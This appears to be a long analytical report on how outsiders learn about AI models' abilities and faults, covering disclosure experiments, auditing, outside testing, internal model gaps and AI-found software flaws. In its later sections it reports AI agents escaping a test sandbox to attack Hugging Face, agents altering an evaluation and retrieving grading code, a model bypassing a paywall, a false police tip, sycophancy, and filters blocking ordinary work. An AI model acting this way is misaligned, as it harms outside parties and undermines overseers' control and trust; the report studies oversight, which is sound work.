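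If half of outsiders are unsuspicious, companies worth less than 33 stay silent even when disclosure is free. Outsiders value these silent companies at 33 on average, twice their average worth. If disclosure costs 10, the threshold for staying silent rises to 47, compared with 20 when all outsiders are suspicious.

These findings bear on whether AI companies would volunteer what their models can do. A company might want to hide from investors that its model is weak, or from a regulator that its model is dangerously strong. In the second case, the company hopes the regulator will underestimate the model. A regulator who assumes that a silent company's model is about as capable as any other makes the receivers' mistake in reverse, by guessing too low.

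The need for feedback is a particular problem if companies sell only discoveries. Outsiders can judge how much an omission matters after a few releases if the models are on open sale. When a company keeps its model in-house, the missing facts may never come out, so outsiders can't learn from their mistakes. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, cites the experiment and concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A regulator could do this by publishing the questions each company declined to answer.

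Large investors are probably more suspicious than players in a laboratory, because they employ analysts and have far more money at stake. Legislators and the public may behave more like the players. All of these groups may also have a disadvantage that the players don't. A receiver in the game knows that the sender has a secret, but outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists, and then they can't infer anything from a company's silence about it.

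### Can buyers tell good work from bad?

Customers might learn what a company doesn't tell the public, because they see some of the results of the work they pay for. How much they learn depends on what they buy. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it, and a diner knows after one meal whether a restaurant is good. But a driver whose car runs well with a new gearbox still doesn't know whether the old one needed replacing. Economists call such a repair a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973.

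*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses the term "credence goods" for goods whose benefit buyers can observe without being able to judge whether they got the type or quality they needed. Other economists use it for qualities that are expensive to check even after purchase, such as whether a fishing crew caught a tuna without harming dolphins. Discoveries from an AI model can be credence goods in both senses. A software maker that pays for a search of its code can't tell whether a cheaper search would have been enough, and the results don't show which model did the work.

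The seller of a credence good can cheat by doing too little (undertreatment), doing more than the customer needs (overtreatment) or billing for work it didn't do (overcharging). An AI company could stop a search early and call it thorough. It could also run its most expensive model on a problem that an old model could solve, or run the old model and bill for the expensive one.

Dulleck and colleagues studied such cheating in a game with 936 undergraduates, who played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem and didn't know which. The seller found out once the buyer agreed to trade. The major treatment solved either problem, but the minor treatment solved only a minor one. Sellers posted a price for each treatment in advance. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and a major one cost 6, while a solution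 was worth 10 points to the buyer. A player who didn't trade received 1.6 points. Students earned an average of 14 euros for about an hour and a half.

The experimenters varied four conditions. Under liability, a seller had to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, a seller could charge only for the treatment they supplied. Reputation meant that buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition meant that buyers could choose among four sellers. Combining these conditions gave 16 versions of the game, and each student played only one.

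With none of the four conditions, purely selfish players should not trade at all. A seller would always supply the minor treatment and charge for the major one. The buyer would then have an even chance of a solution, worth 5 points on average, and the highest whole-number price they would accept is 3 points. The seller would make a profit of 1 point, less than the 1.6 from refusing to trade. Economic theory predicts that either liability or verifiability would fix this completely.

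Liability worked almost as well as predicted, but verifiability alone had no effect. The table shows efficiency, the percentage of possible gains from trade that players achieved.

| Rule for sellers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| Verifiability | 16 | 30 | 34 | 46 |
| Liability | 84 | 72 | 92 | 96 |
| Liability and verifiability | 81 | 71 | 88 | 93 |

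Hardly any sellers chose prices that gave them the same profit on both treatments, although such prices should have attracted buyers and made verifiability work. Charging 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one, for instance, would have earned them 4 points either way. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which earned them 4 points for the minor treatment and only 2 for the major one. Sellers therefore still had a reason to undertreat when they had to bill honestly, and they undertreated 60 per cent of buyers with a major problem, compared with 53 per cent when they could also lie on the bill.

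In games with no rule for sellers, reputation raised the share of buyers who traded from 45 to 63 per cent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent. But undertreatment hardly changed, at 56 per cent, and buyers earned less on average than if they had refused every offer. Competition lowered prices by about two points, but undertreatment stayed common. Combining verifiability, reputation and competition gave the best result without liability, cutting undertreatment to 36 per cent.

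Even with none of the four conditions in place, 27 per cent of sellers supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds. But buyers couldn't easily identify these sellers, because a cheating seller also satisfied every buyer with a minor problem.

Earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran found much larger benefits from reputation. Their game is a special case of this one in which every buyer has a major problem, so buyers always detect undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference, since a good reputation is worth more when cheating is always detected. They also note that buyers in their experiment knew only their own history with a seller. Reputation might have worked better if buyers could have seen everyone's history, though Huck and his co-authors found that this made no difference in their game.

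Whether customers could act as a check on an AI company therefore depends on how often they would notice bad work. A manufacturer that buys a recipe can try it and will soon know if it fails. A search for software flaws is much harder to judge when it finds nothing. If one program in twenty has a serious flaw, a company that ran no search and reported every program clean would be right 19 times out of 20. Its customers would learn about the flawed program only if someone else found the flaw and perhaps exploited it.

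Expert buyers should do better than buyers without expertise. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. A large drug company is likewise better placed than a small charity to judge a compound. But even an expert buyer learns mainly about the discovery it buys rather than the model that produced it.

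Liability was the most effective remedy in the game, but it would protect customers without giving the public much information about the model. A buyer who will receive compensation for a bad result has less need to ask how the seller produced it. Liability is also harder to impose outside a laboratory, because a court may be unable to measure the outcome and the buyer may have contributed to it. If a drug candidate failed in a trial, for example, the AI company could blame the way its customer ran the trial.

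The students played for small sums, and those acting as sellers always knew exactly what a buyer needed. An AI company may not know whether its model's work is good enough, so some bad results would be honest mistakes. Unlike the students, its customers could negotiate contracts, hire experts and compare notes if they hadn't signed confidentiality agreements. The experiment is better evidence that satisfied customers can miss cheating than of how often an AI company would cheat.

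### Do inspectors report honestly on the companies that pay them?

Inspectors could examine a model if customers can't or won't. In many industries, the company being inspected chooses and pays the inspector. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when someone else does both.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The auditors in the study were private firms that visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules against abuse were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Even so, some auditors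 were evidently skipping measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

Working with the regulator, the researchers studied all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit these private audits. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system for two years and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

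- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

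Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. For particles in the air, they reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit and that 73 per cent were in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same pollutant at these plants, 59 per cent of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80 per cent.

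The improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one.

Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old one. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut its electricity for a reading slightly over the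 limit, but did so more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. Without repeat measurements, auditors could have taken the higher fee and still filed false reports. Repeat measurements would have helped less if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

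Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, though both figures rest on strong assumptions. The regulator later adopted much of the scheme. 3ie, which supported the research, dates the formal approval of changes to 2012 and the revised rules to January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account from the research network to which the experimenters belonged, says the new rules required random assignment of auditors. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* says the regulator also followed the advice to pay auditors a predetermined fee. Adoption suggests that the scheme is practical, but doesn't show whether the gains lasted. The researchers measured only two years and warned that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with auditors.

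An AI company could have similar influence over its inspectors even if it didn't pay them. If only the company can run a model, an embedded evaluator depends on it for access. An evaluator who expects a harsh report to end the arrangement has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hoping for next year's fee. The Gujarat results suggest that banning false reports would not be enough to prevent this leniency. A regulator could choose the evaluators itself, pay them from a levy on all AI companies and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Assignments might need to last several years, because a new evaluator would need time to learn how the company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of several years for financial auditors for the same reason.

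The largest difference is what the inspectors measure. The colleges in Gujarat could take another sample from the same chimney, using the same standard method, and compare it with a legal limit. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon has no such limit, and two competent teams could get different results because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from, whereas a regulator might find only a few groups able to test a frontier model. Repeating a test could be easier in one way, because a stored copy of a model doesn't change from day to day as emissions do. But the company would have to keep that copy, let the second team use it and prove that it was the version its staff had been running.

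## What testers and customers learn from released models

Anyone can check the reported scores of an AI model on open sale by sending it the same questions, much as an engineering college in Gujarat could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again. Outsiders learned a good deal this way in 2026. They learned far less about the models that companies were using but not yet selling, and most of that came from the companies.

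### What outside tests have found

Testers send problems to a model through its API and grade its answers to short questions against an answer key. For longer tasks, they give the model a computer to work on, sometimes for hours, and then check whether the software it wrote runs. Testers must also choose settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers, which can change the score a lot.

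The firm Artificial Analysis has a test called AA-Omniscience, which measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. If a model gives *w* wrong answers and declines to answer *d* questions, its "hallucination rate" is roughly

*h* = *w* / (*w* + *d*).

The rate is the share of the questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining, so it can be high even when most of the model's answers are correct. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 8, while another gets 40 right and 24 wrong and declines 36. The first has the worse rate, 60 per cent against 40, but gives half as many false answers. A careful customer would want both figures, and anyone can work them out if the model is on sale.

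Outside tests can also explain problems that users notice. When Anthropic's public model Fable 5 came back on sale in July after an export ban, many users thought it had got worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that an outside benchmarking firm found the cause in a day. The model was unchanged, but a classifier, a program that screens requests, was quietly passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8.

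When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it published how much the safeguards reduced the model's performance. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, its less restricted counterpart, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. The July episode may or may not have prompted this, but a company gives up very little by publishing a number that outsiders could find in a day.

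Some testers get access to a model before the public does. METR, a nonprofit, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, including automating AI research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 through the API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's ability and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so.

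By September, METR was relying more on what Anthropic told it. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of API access and ran a few tests, but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten working days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Performance on that same task was a main reason METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at work with checkable answers. METR took no payment for these three assessments. It drafted each summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final version.

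*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's review of public models in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". API access is still enough to find out how often a model guesses. But even expert testers now depend partly on the company to answer the hardest questions about the strongest models.

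Outside testers may be testing a model with its safeguards on. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, said that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without the filters that restrict AI research. Another pointed out that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for a test before release. A tester who gets only the filtered version may underestimate what the company's staff can do with the same model.

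### The gap between internal and public models

Testing a public model reveals little about a better one that the company's staff are already using. The most detailed public evidence on that difference, the internal-external gap, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which mainly examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

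METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so the comparison depends on test scores that Anthropic supplied (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

METR compared the models on an index. The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to put models on one scale even when they have not all taken the same tests. It uses item response theory, a method for comparing exam candidates who sat different papers. In a simple version, a model of ability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* should get a share *s* of the marks, where

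log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* × (*C* − *D*)

and *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. If *C* equals *D*, the model should get half the marks. If *a* is 0.1, a model five points better should get 62 per cent. But on a test that is 40 points too easy, the same five points would raise the score only from 98.2 to 98.9 per cent, and a few badly written questions could hide the difference. This is one reason why the strongest models are hard to place.

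Anthropic has its own version, usually called the AECI. *Epoch AI*, an online reference page, says it uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results link the two sets of data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

Measurements of the same model can also differ. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that outsiders' estimates on Epoch's public index put the first Mythos model on the existing trend, while Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in roughly two. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's.

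METR's chart shows Anthropic's public models and internal snapshots, which are versions of a model saved at some stage of its training. It places each snapshot at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. The snapshots include an early version of Mythos Preview from late February 2026, a "Model 4" from late September, and "Model 3 Early", the version of Mythos 5.2 that METR had tested before release.

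In a short post on 24 November, Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used the chart to calculate an average gap. For each day from late February to late September, Brinton took the difference between the best internal model and the best public one. Over *N* days, the average is

*G* = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*I* − *P*) for each day,

where *I* and *P* are the scores of the two models. It came to about 5 points. Counting the weeks when Fable 5 was off the market raised it to 5.4, and another adjustment lowered it to 4.5.

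Points mean little until they are converted into time. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redrew METR's chart in several ways, used a trend of 29 points a year. At that rate, 5 points is about two months of progress, and Brinton's other two figures come out within about a week of that. If 29 points a year is the faster pace since October 2025, which METR's main analysis put at 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. Five points would then have been nearly four months of progress.

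As a rough check, release dates make an average wait of two months plausible. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, and METR published them on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later. The longest wait was for the first Mythos models. Most of Anthropic's staff had the early version of Mythos Preview from late February. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reported that a preview went to about 150 organisations from April, but the public got nothing of that class until Fable 5 in June, more than three months after the staff.

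The gap is smaller just after a release. dprkay noticed that two of the internal snapshots have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress. The average gap of 5 points therefore includes long periods when staff had a new model that the public didn't have yet.

Brinton's figure covers one company over seven months and is based on a handful of internal snapshots, so an error in one score would affect many days of the average. Scores on such an index can be quite uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the public version of the index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the whole gap. The AECI also measures mostly well-specified tasks. Two months is a reasonable estimate of how far the public was behind Anthropic's staff on such tasks in 2026, but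 it could easily be wrong by several weeks.

Outsiders could not have produced even this estimate without Anthropic's help. They didn't know which snapshots existed, when staff got them, or how they scored, and the scale consists largely of tests that only Anthropic can run. Anthropic could also redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

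The internal scores are useful for measuring the gap and also for testing whether progress has accelerated. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone with only the public models could have claimed that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the internal models rule out this possibility. dprkay is less sure that the jump can be dismissed and finds that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, to about 1.6 times the old pace, also fits well.

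The estimates vary widely in any case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. But people who see only released models are short of the most recent data on whether AI research is speeding up, which is the data they would most like to have.

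A company's public reports don't necessarily replace what outsiders learn from using its models. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than double. Brinsa describes a private version of the report that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubt no customer could have raised by using Claude.

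*Model access for third-parties* predicted that public models would lag the best internal ones by three to six months, which is longer than Brinton's average. The author also thought it plausible that Mythos-level models would be the last that almost anyone could buy. A surprised reader asked how the companies would keep their revenue growing without releasing better models. The author replied that the chance of this happening was perhaps 10 per cent. Anthropic has released several models since.

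The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that a public release takes a lot of work that doesn't help build the next model, such as building safeguards, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, dealing with lawyers and training the model to design slides. He argues that as AI research speeds up, this work will delay more progress, and the revenue from selling access will look small compared with the reward for reaching superintelligence first. Patel would require companies to release a model before using it to build its successor.

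The same delay would matter more if progress got faster. At 29 points a year, a two-month delay amounts to about 5 points of progress, but it would amount to nearly 10 if the pace doubled.

### Faults that users exposed

Users can only report on the model they have, but they have found faults in released models that the company's own checks missed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people and endorse almost anything they suggested. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in standard tests and that a small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release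 checks tested for flattery.

The trial users' approval is a reason for caution about relying on customers to find a model's faults. People may enjoy a flattering answer, and a single compliment about a business plan isn't obviously a fault. The fault becomes clear when thousands of people compare answers and find that the model praises all their business plans. A company that sold discoveries would have no outside users to make this comparison, though fewer people would receive flattering answers.

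Many complaints are less dramatic. A researcher at Forethought, a research organisation, commented under *Model access for third-parties* that Fable often blocked ordinary work such as reviewing documents. One such complaint is weak evidence, but several made it easier to tell that the filters were blocking harmless requests.

Companies can discourage people from looking for faults even when a model is on sale. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies were implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who exposed safety flaws, and that these researchers needed the kind of protection that already existed for people who report security flaws. The threat of a ban gives researchers who depend on an account a reason to be careful about what they publish, though a ban restrains them less than never having had access.

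### Faults that customers could not have seen

The most serious known incident of 2026 involved no customers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

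Millar (2026) reports in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that OpenAI admitted in July that it had lost control of a model in a test environment. Millar doesn't say whether OpenAI or the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the break-in first. If Hugging Face did, a victim with its own computers and records could act as a check, but if OpenAI did, the public depended on OpenAI to disclose it. Either way, people paying for ChatGPT could not have noticed it, and METR needed OpenAI's co-operation to find out what the agents had been doing.

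Another incident that month had no outside victim. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change the settings of an evaluation and retrieve private grading code. The public knows about this because OpenAI published a short report. Without it, outsiders would have had no damaged server to alert them to the incident.

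According to Millar's timeline, Gemini hacked the systems of three other companies in May, but Google did not tell the public until 18 September, four months later.

The public also tends to learn of smaller incidents through the company responsible. Bot Mutiny summarises an Axios report that, during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia without being asked. Anthropic confirmed this and said Claude had not reached any individual voter's records.

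*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses a case from Anthropic's account of incidents involving its agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a police tip form claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene. The Philadelphia Police Department received the tip, but it was flagged as spam and never reached an investigator. A blank name and a few lines of text would hardly have led the police to an AI company.

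These cases came to light because companies admitted to them, confirmed them or were found out, so they do not show how many others there have been. They do suggest that a case is more likely to come to light when it harms someone outside the company. A model that searches for proofs or screens molecules on the company's own computers would seldom harm anyone outside it.

Customers also can't see which safeguards apply inside a company. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". In 2025, Stix and colleagues had found no public evidence either way. A refusal from Claude or ChatGPT shows a customer that the public version has a filter, but not whether the version that staff use has one.

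METR has seen more than customers can. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in the first half of the year for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. This finding is much more alarming than anything in the user complaints, and METR needed an invitation from each company to reach it.

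### Running a model or buying a result

Customers who buy discoveries differ from those who buy access in several ways that affect what the public learns. The second column below describes what happens now, and the third is mostly a prediction because the business of selling discoveries hardly exists yet.

| | Customer runs the model | Customer buys a result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | Thousands to millions | Perhaps a few dozen |
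| What each observes | Successes, failures and refusals on tasks they chose | What the seller decided to deliver |
| Confidentiality | Standard terms, the same for most customers | Negotiated, and probably strict |
| Comparing suppliers | The same task can go to several models | A second search costs as much as the first |
| Interest in speaking out | A complaint may bring a fix | A complaint may devalue the purchase |

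Standard terms can give customers a lot of freedom to discuss what they find. The *AWS Service Terms* of Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that resells access to AI models, have long let customers publish benchmark results if they include all the information needed to repeat the test. Some database software licences forbid publishing benchmarks, and an AI company could try the same. Such a ban would be hard to enforce on millions of people but easy to enforce on thirty known buyers.

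A manufacturer that has paid for exclusive use of a discovery would also want secrecy. Even if the discovery turns out to be unreliable, the manufacturer may prefer to keep quiet, because a public complaint would cast doubt on its own products and help rivals avoid the same mistake. A programmer, by contrast, can complain online about a bad coding model without losing anything.

The number of people who will hear about a fault depends on more than the number of buyers. The expected number of public reports is

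*R* = *N* × *f* × *v* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of tasks or results that customers see, *f* is the share with the fault, *v* is the chance that a customer recognises it and *s* is the chance that a customer who recognises it says so in public.

Suppose a model has a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. If 40 million people, about as many as the smaller customers Anthropic has now, each gave the model one task, about 400 would meet the fault. If one in ten of them recognised it and one in ten of those spoke out, there would be about four public reports. If 50 expert buyers instead each received 200 results from the same model, the chance that any of those 10,000 results had the fault would be less than 10 per cent, so the buyers would probably never encounter it, however expert they were.

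Expert buyers are better than ordinary users at finding faults that are common but subtle. If one result in 50 contains an error that only a well-equipped laboratory can find, the 50 buyers will receive about 200 such results and might recognise 180 of them, while ordinary users will recognise none. A few large buyers may therefore inspect results more closely than millions of small ones, and they can afford to. A drug company with $100 million at stake on a compound will test it far more thoroughly than anyone tests a chatbot's answer. It might also notice patterns across its 200 results that nobody would see in one. But if the buyers' contracts forbid them to speak, *s* is zero and the public hears about none of the 180 errors.

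About 150 organisations had the Mythos preview from April and were well placed to judge its cybersecurity abilities. People outside the group still disagreed about whether those abilities were overhyped, and *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiled what public evidence there was. Buyers of finished discoveries would know less than those organisations, which could at least run the model.

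Experts can also buy access to a model that is sold openly. A drug company, for example, can run thousands of its own problems through the model and count the failures, which it could not do if it bought only the results. The expert-buyer argument favours selling discoveries only if the buyers get something that access doesn't provide, such as records of failed attempts or a look at how the company runs the model.

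Powerful buyers in other industries sometimes get the right to inspect production. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies lets the government inspect and test goods "at all places and times, including the period of manufacture". Under a similar clause, a government that bought a search for software flaws could watch the search and learn how many attempts it took, which model did the work and what the staff discarded. It would know more about an unreleased model than any API customer could. The dulling effect that Dulleck and colleagues found when buyers can't judge what they need would also be weaker, because the buyer could see whether the seller had stopped early.

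Few customers can insist on a clause giving them the right to inspect, because a company with a discovery that several firms want can sell to whichever asks the fewest questions. A customer that did get this right would not necessarily be allowed to publish what it found. METR's agreement with Anthropic came closer to allowing publication, since METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A large buyer could ask for the same term, but it would be bargaining for the public's benefit and would probably have to give up something it wanted more, such as a lower price.

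## Vulnerabilities found by AI

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something its owner didn't intend to allow, such as reading other people's messages or taking over the computer. In 2026 AI companies found thousands of vulnerabilities, some of them with models that the public could not use. As a result, outsiders have had more practice judging models by their discoveries in software security than in any other field.

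### Who pays for a secret flaw

A flaw is most valuable while few people know about it. Once users have installed the maker's fix, attackers can't use the flaw and defenders no longer need to guard against it. Until then, several kinds of buyer may pay to learn about it.

Software makers pay for reports of flaws so they can repair their products. Many offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw privately. OpenAI's top reward is now nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Security firms buy such reports, or pay people to look for flaws, to protect their customers while the maker works on a fix.

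Brokers buy flaws to resell, mostly to governments, which use them for spying, police work and military operations. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. That price was for a complete and reliable attack, so it isn't directly comparable with a bounty for a single flaw. But a broker's customer is also paying for the flaw to stay open, which the maker doesn't want.

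### How a finder reports a flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first confirms that it is real, then tells the maker privately, and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews each report that an automated system produces. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that a human researcher has generally confirmed each flaw Anthropic reports.

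The finder then writes to the software's maker or, if the software is open source, to its maintainers, who are often volunteers. A good report explains how to reproduce the problem, and Anthropic adds a draft fix when it has one. The maintainers check the report, write a fix and release it. If they don't answer within 30 days, Anthropic takes the matter to an outside coordinator. From January, it will do so after 15 days. Finally, the finder publishes the details so that users can see why they should update and other programmers can learn from the mistake.

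Deadlines for publishing flaws are contentious. Without one, a maker could leave a flaw unfixed for years while its customers assumed they were safe, but publishing an unfixed flaw also tells attackers about it. On 13 November, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced new deadlines for Project Zero, the Google team that looks for security flaws. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened that company's deadlines too. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no timetable.

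| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for publishing | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others | None | 90 days; 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |
| If the maker fixes the flaw early | Full details 45 days after the fix, or 30 from January | Usually publishes only with the maker's consent | Same date, unless the maker asks for an earlier one |
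| If the maker needs longer | May grant 14 days | Decides case by case | Rare exceptions only |
| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | May publish without consent | A separate Google policy applies |

Anthropic and Google give much the same reason for hurrying. The old deadlines were based on the assumption that someone else was unlikely to find the same flaw within three months, and AI has made a second discovery much more likely. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a recent case in which the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw. OpenAI then spent two months helping PHP's maintainers and companies such as Cloudflare prepare protections before anyone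 published. It has since drawn on the experience to create a five-stage plan under which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*.

These policies are promises that the companies can change. OpenAI writes that its policy confers no rights on anyone. Anthropic admitted in its November announcement that it had not published some serious flaws after its own 90-day limit had passed, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Google makes it easier for outsiders to notice a missed deadline. Since July 2025, Project Zero has named the maker, the product and the date within about a week of reporting a flaw, and Big Sleep, Google's AI flaw finder, has done the same on a trial basis (Willis, 2025).

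### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to find and fix flaws in important software. The group consisted of eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations. Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

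Partners had to use the model for defence. At first they also had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic relaxed this rule in May. Partners could then say they were taking part and could share findings with regulators, maintainers or the public, if they followed the usual standards for disclosing flaws. Financial regulators had been pressing for this in private, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. But each partner decides whether to share, and a software maker may not want to reveal how many flaws the model found in its products.

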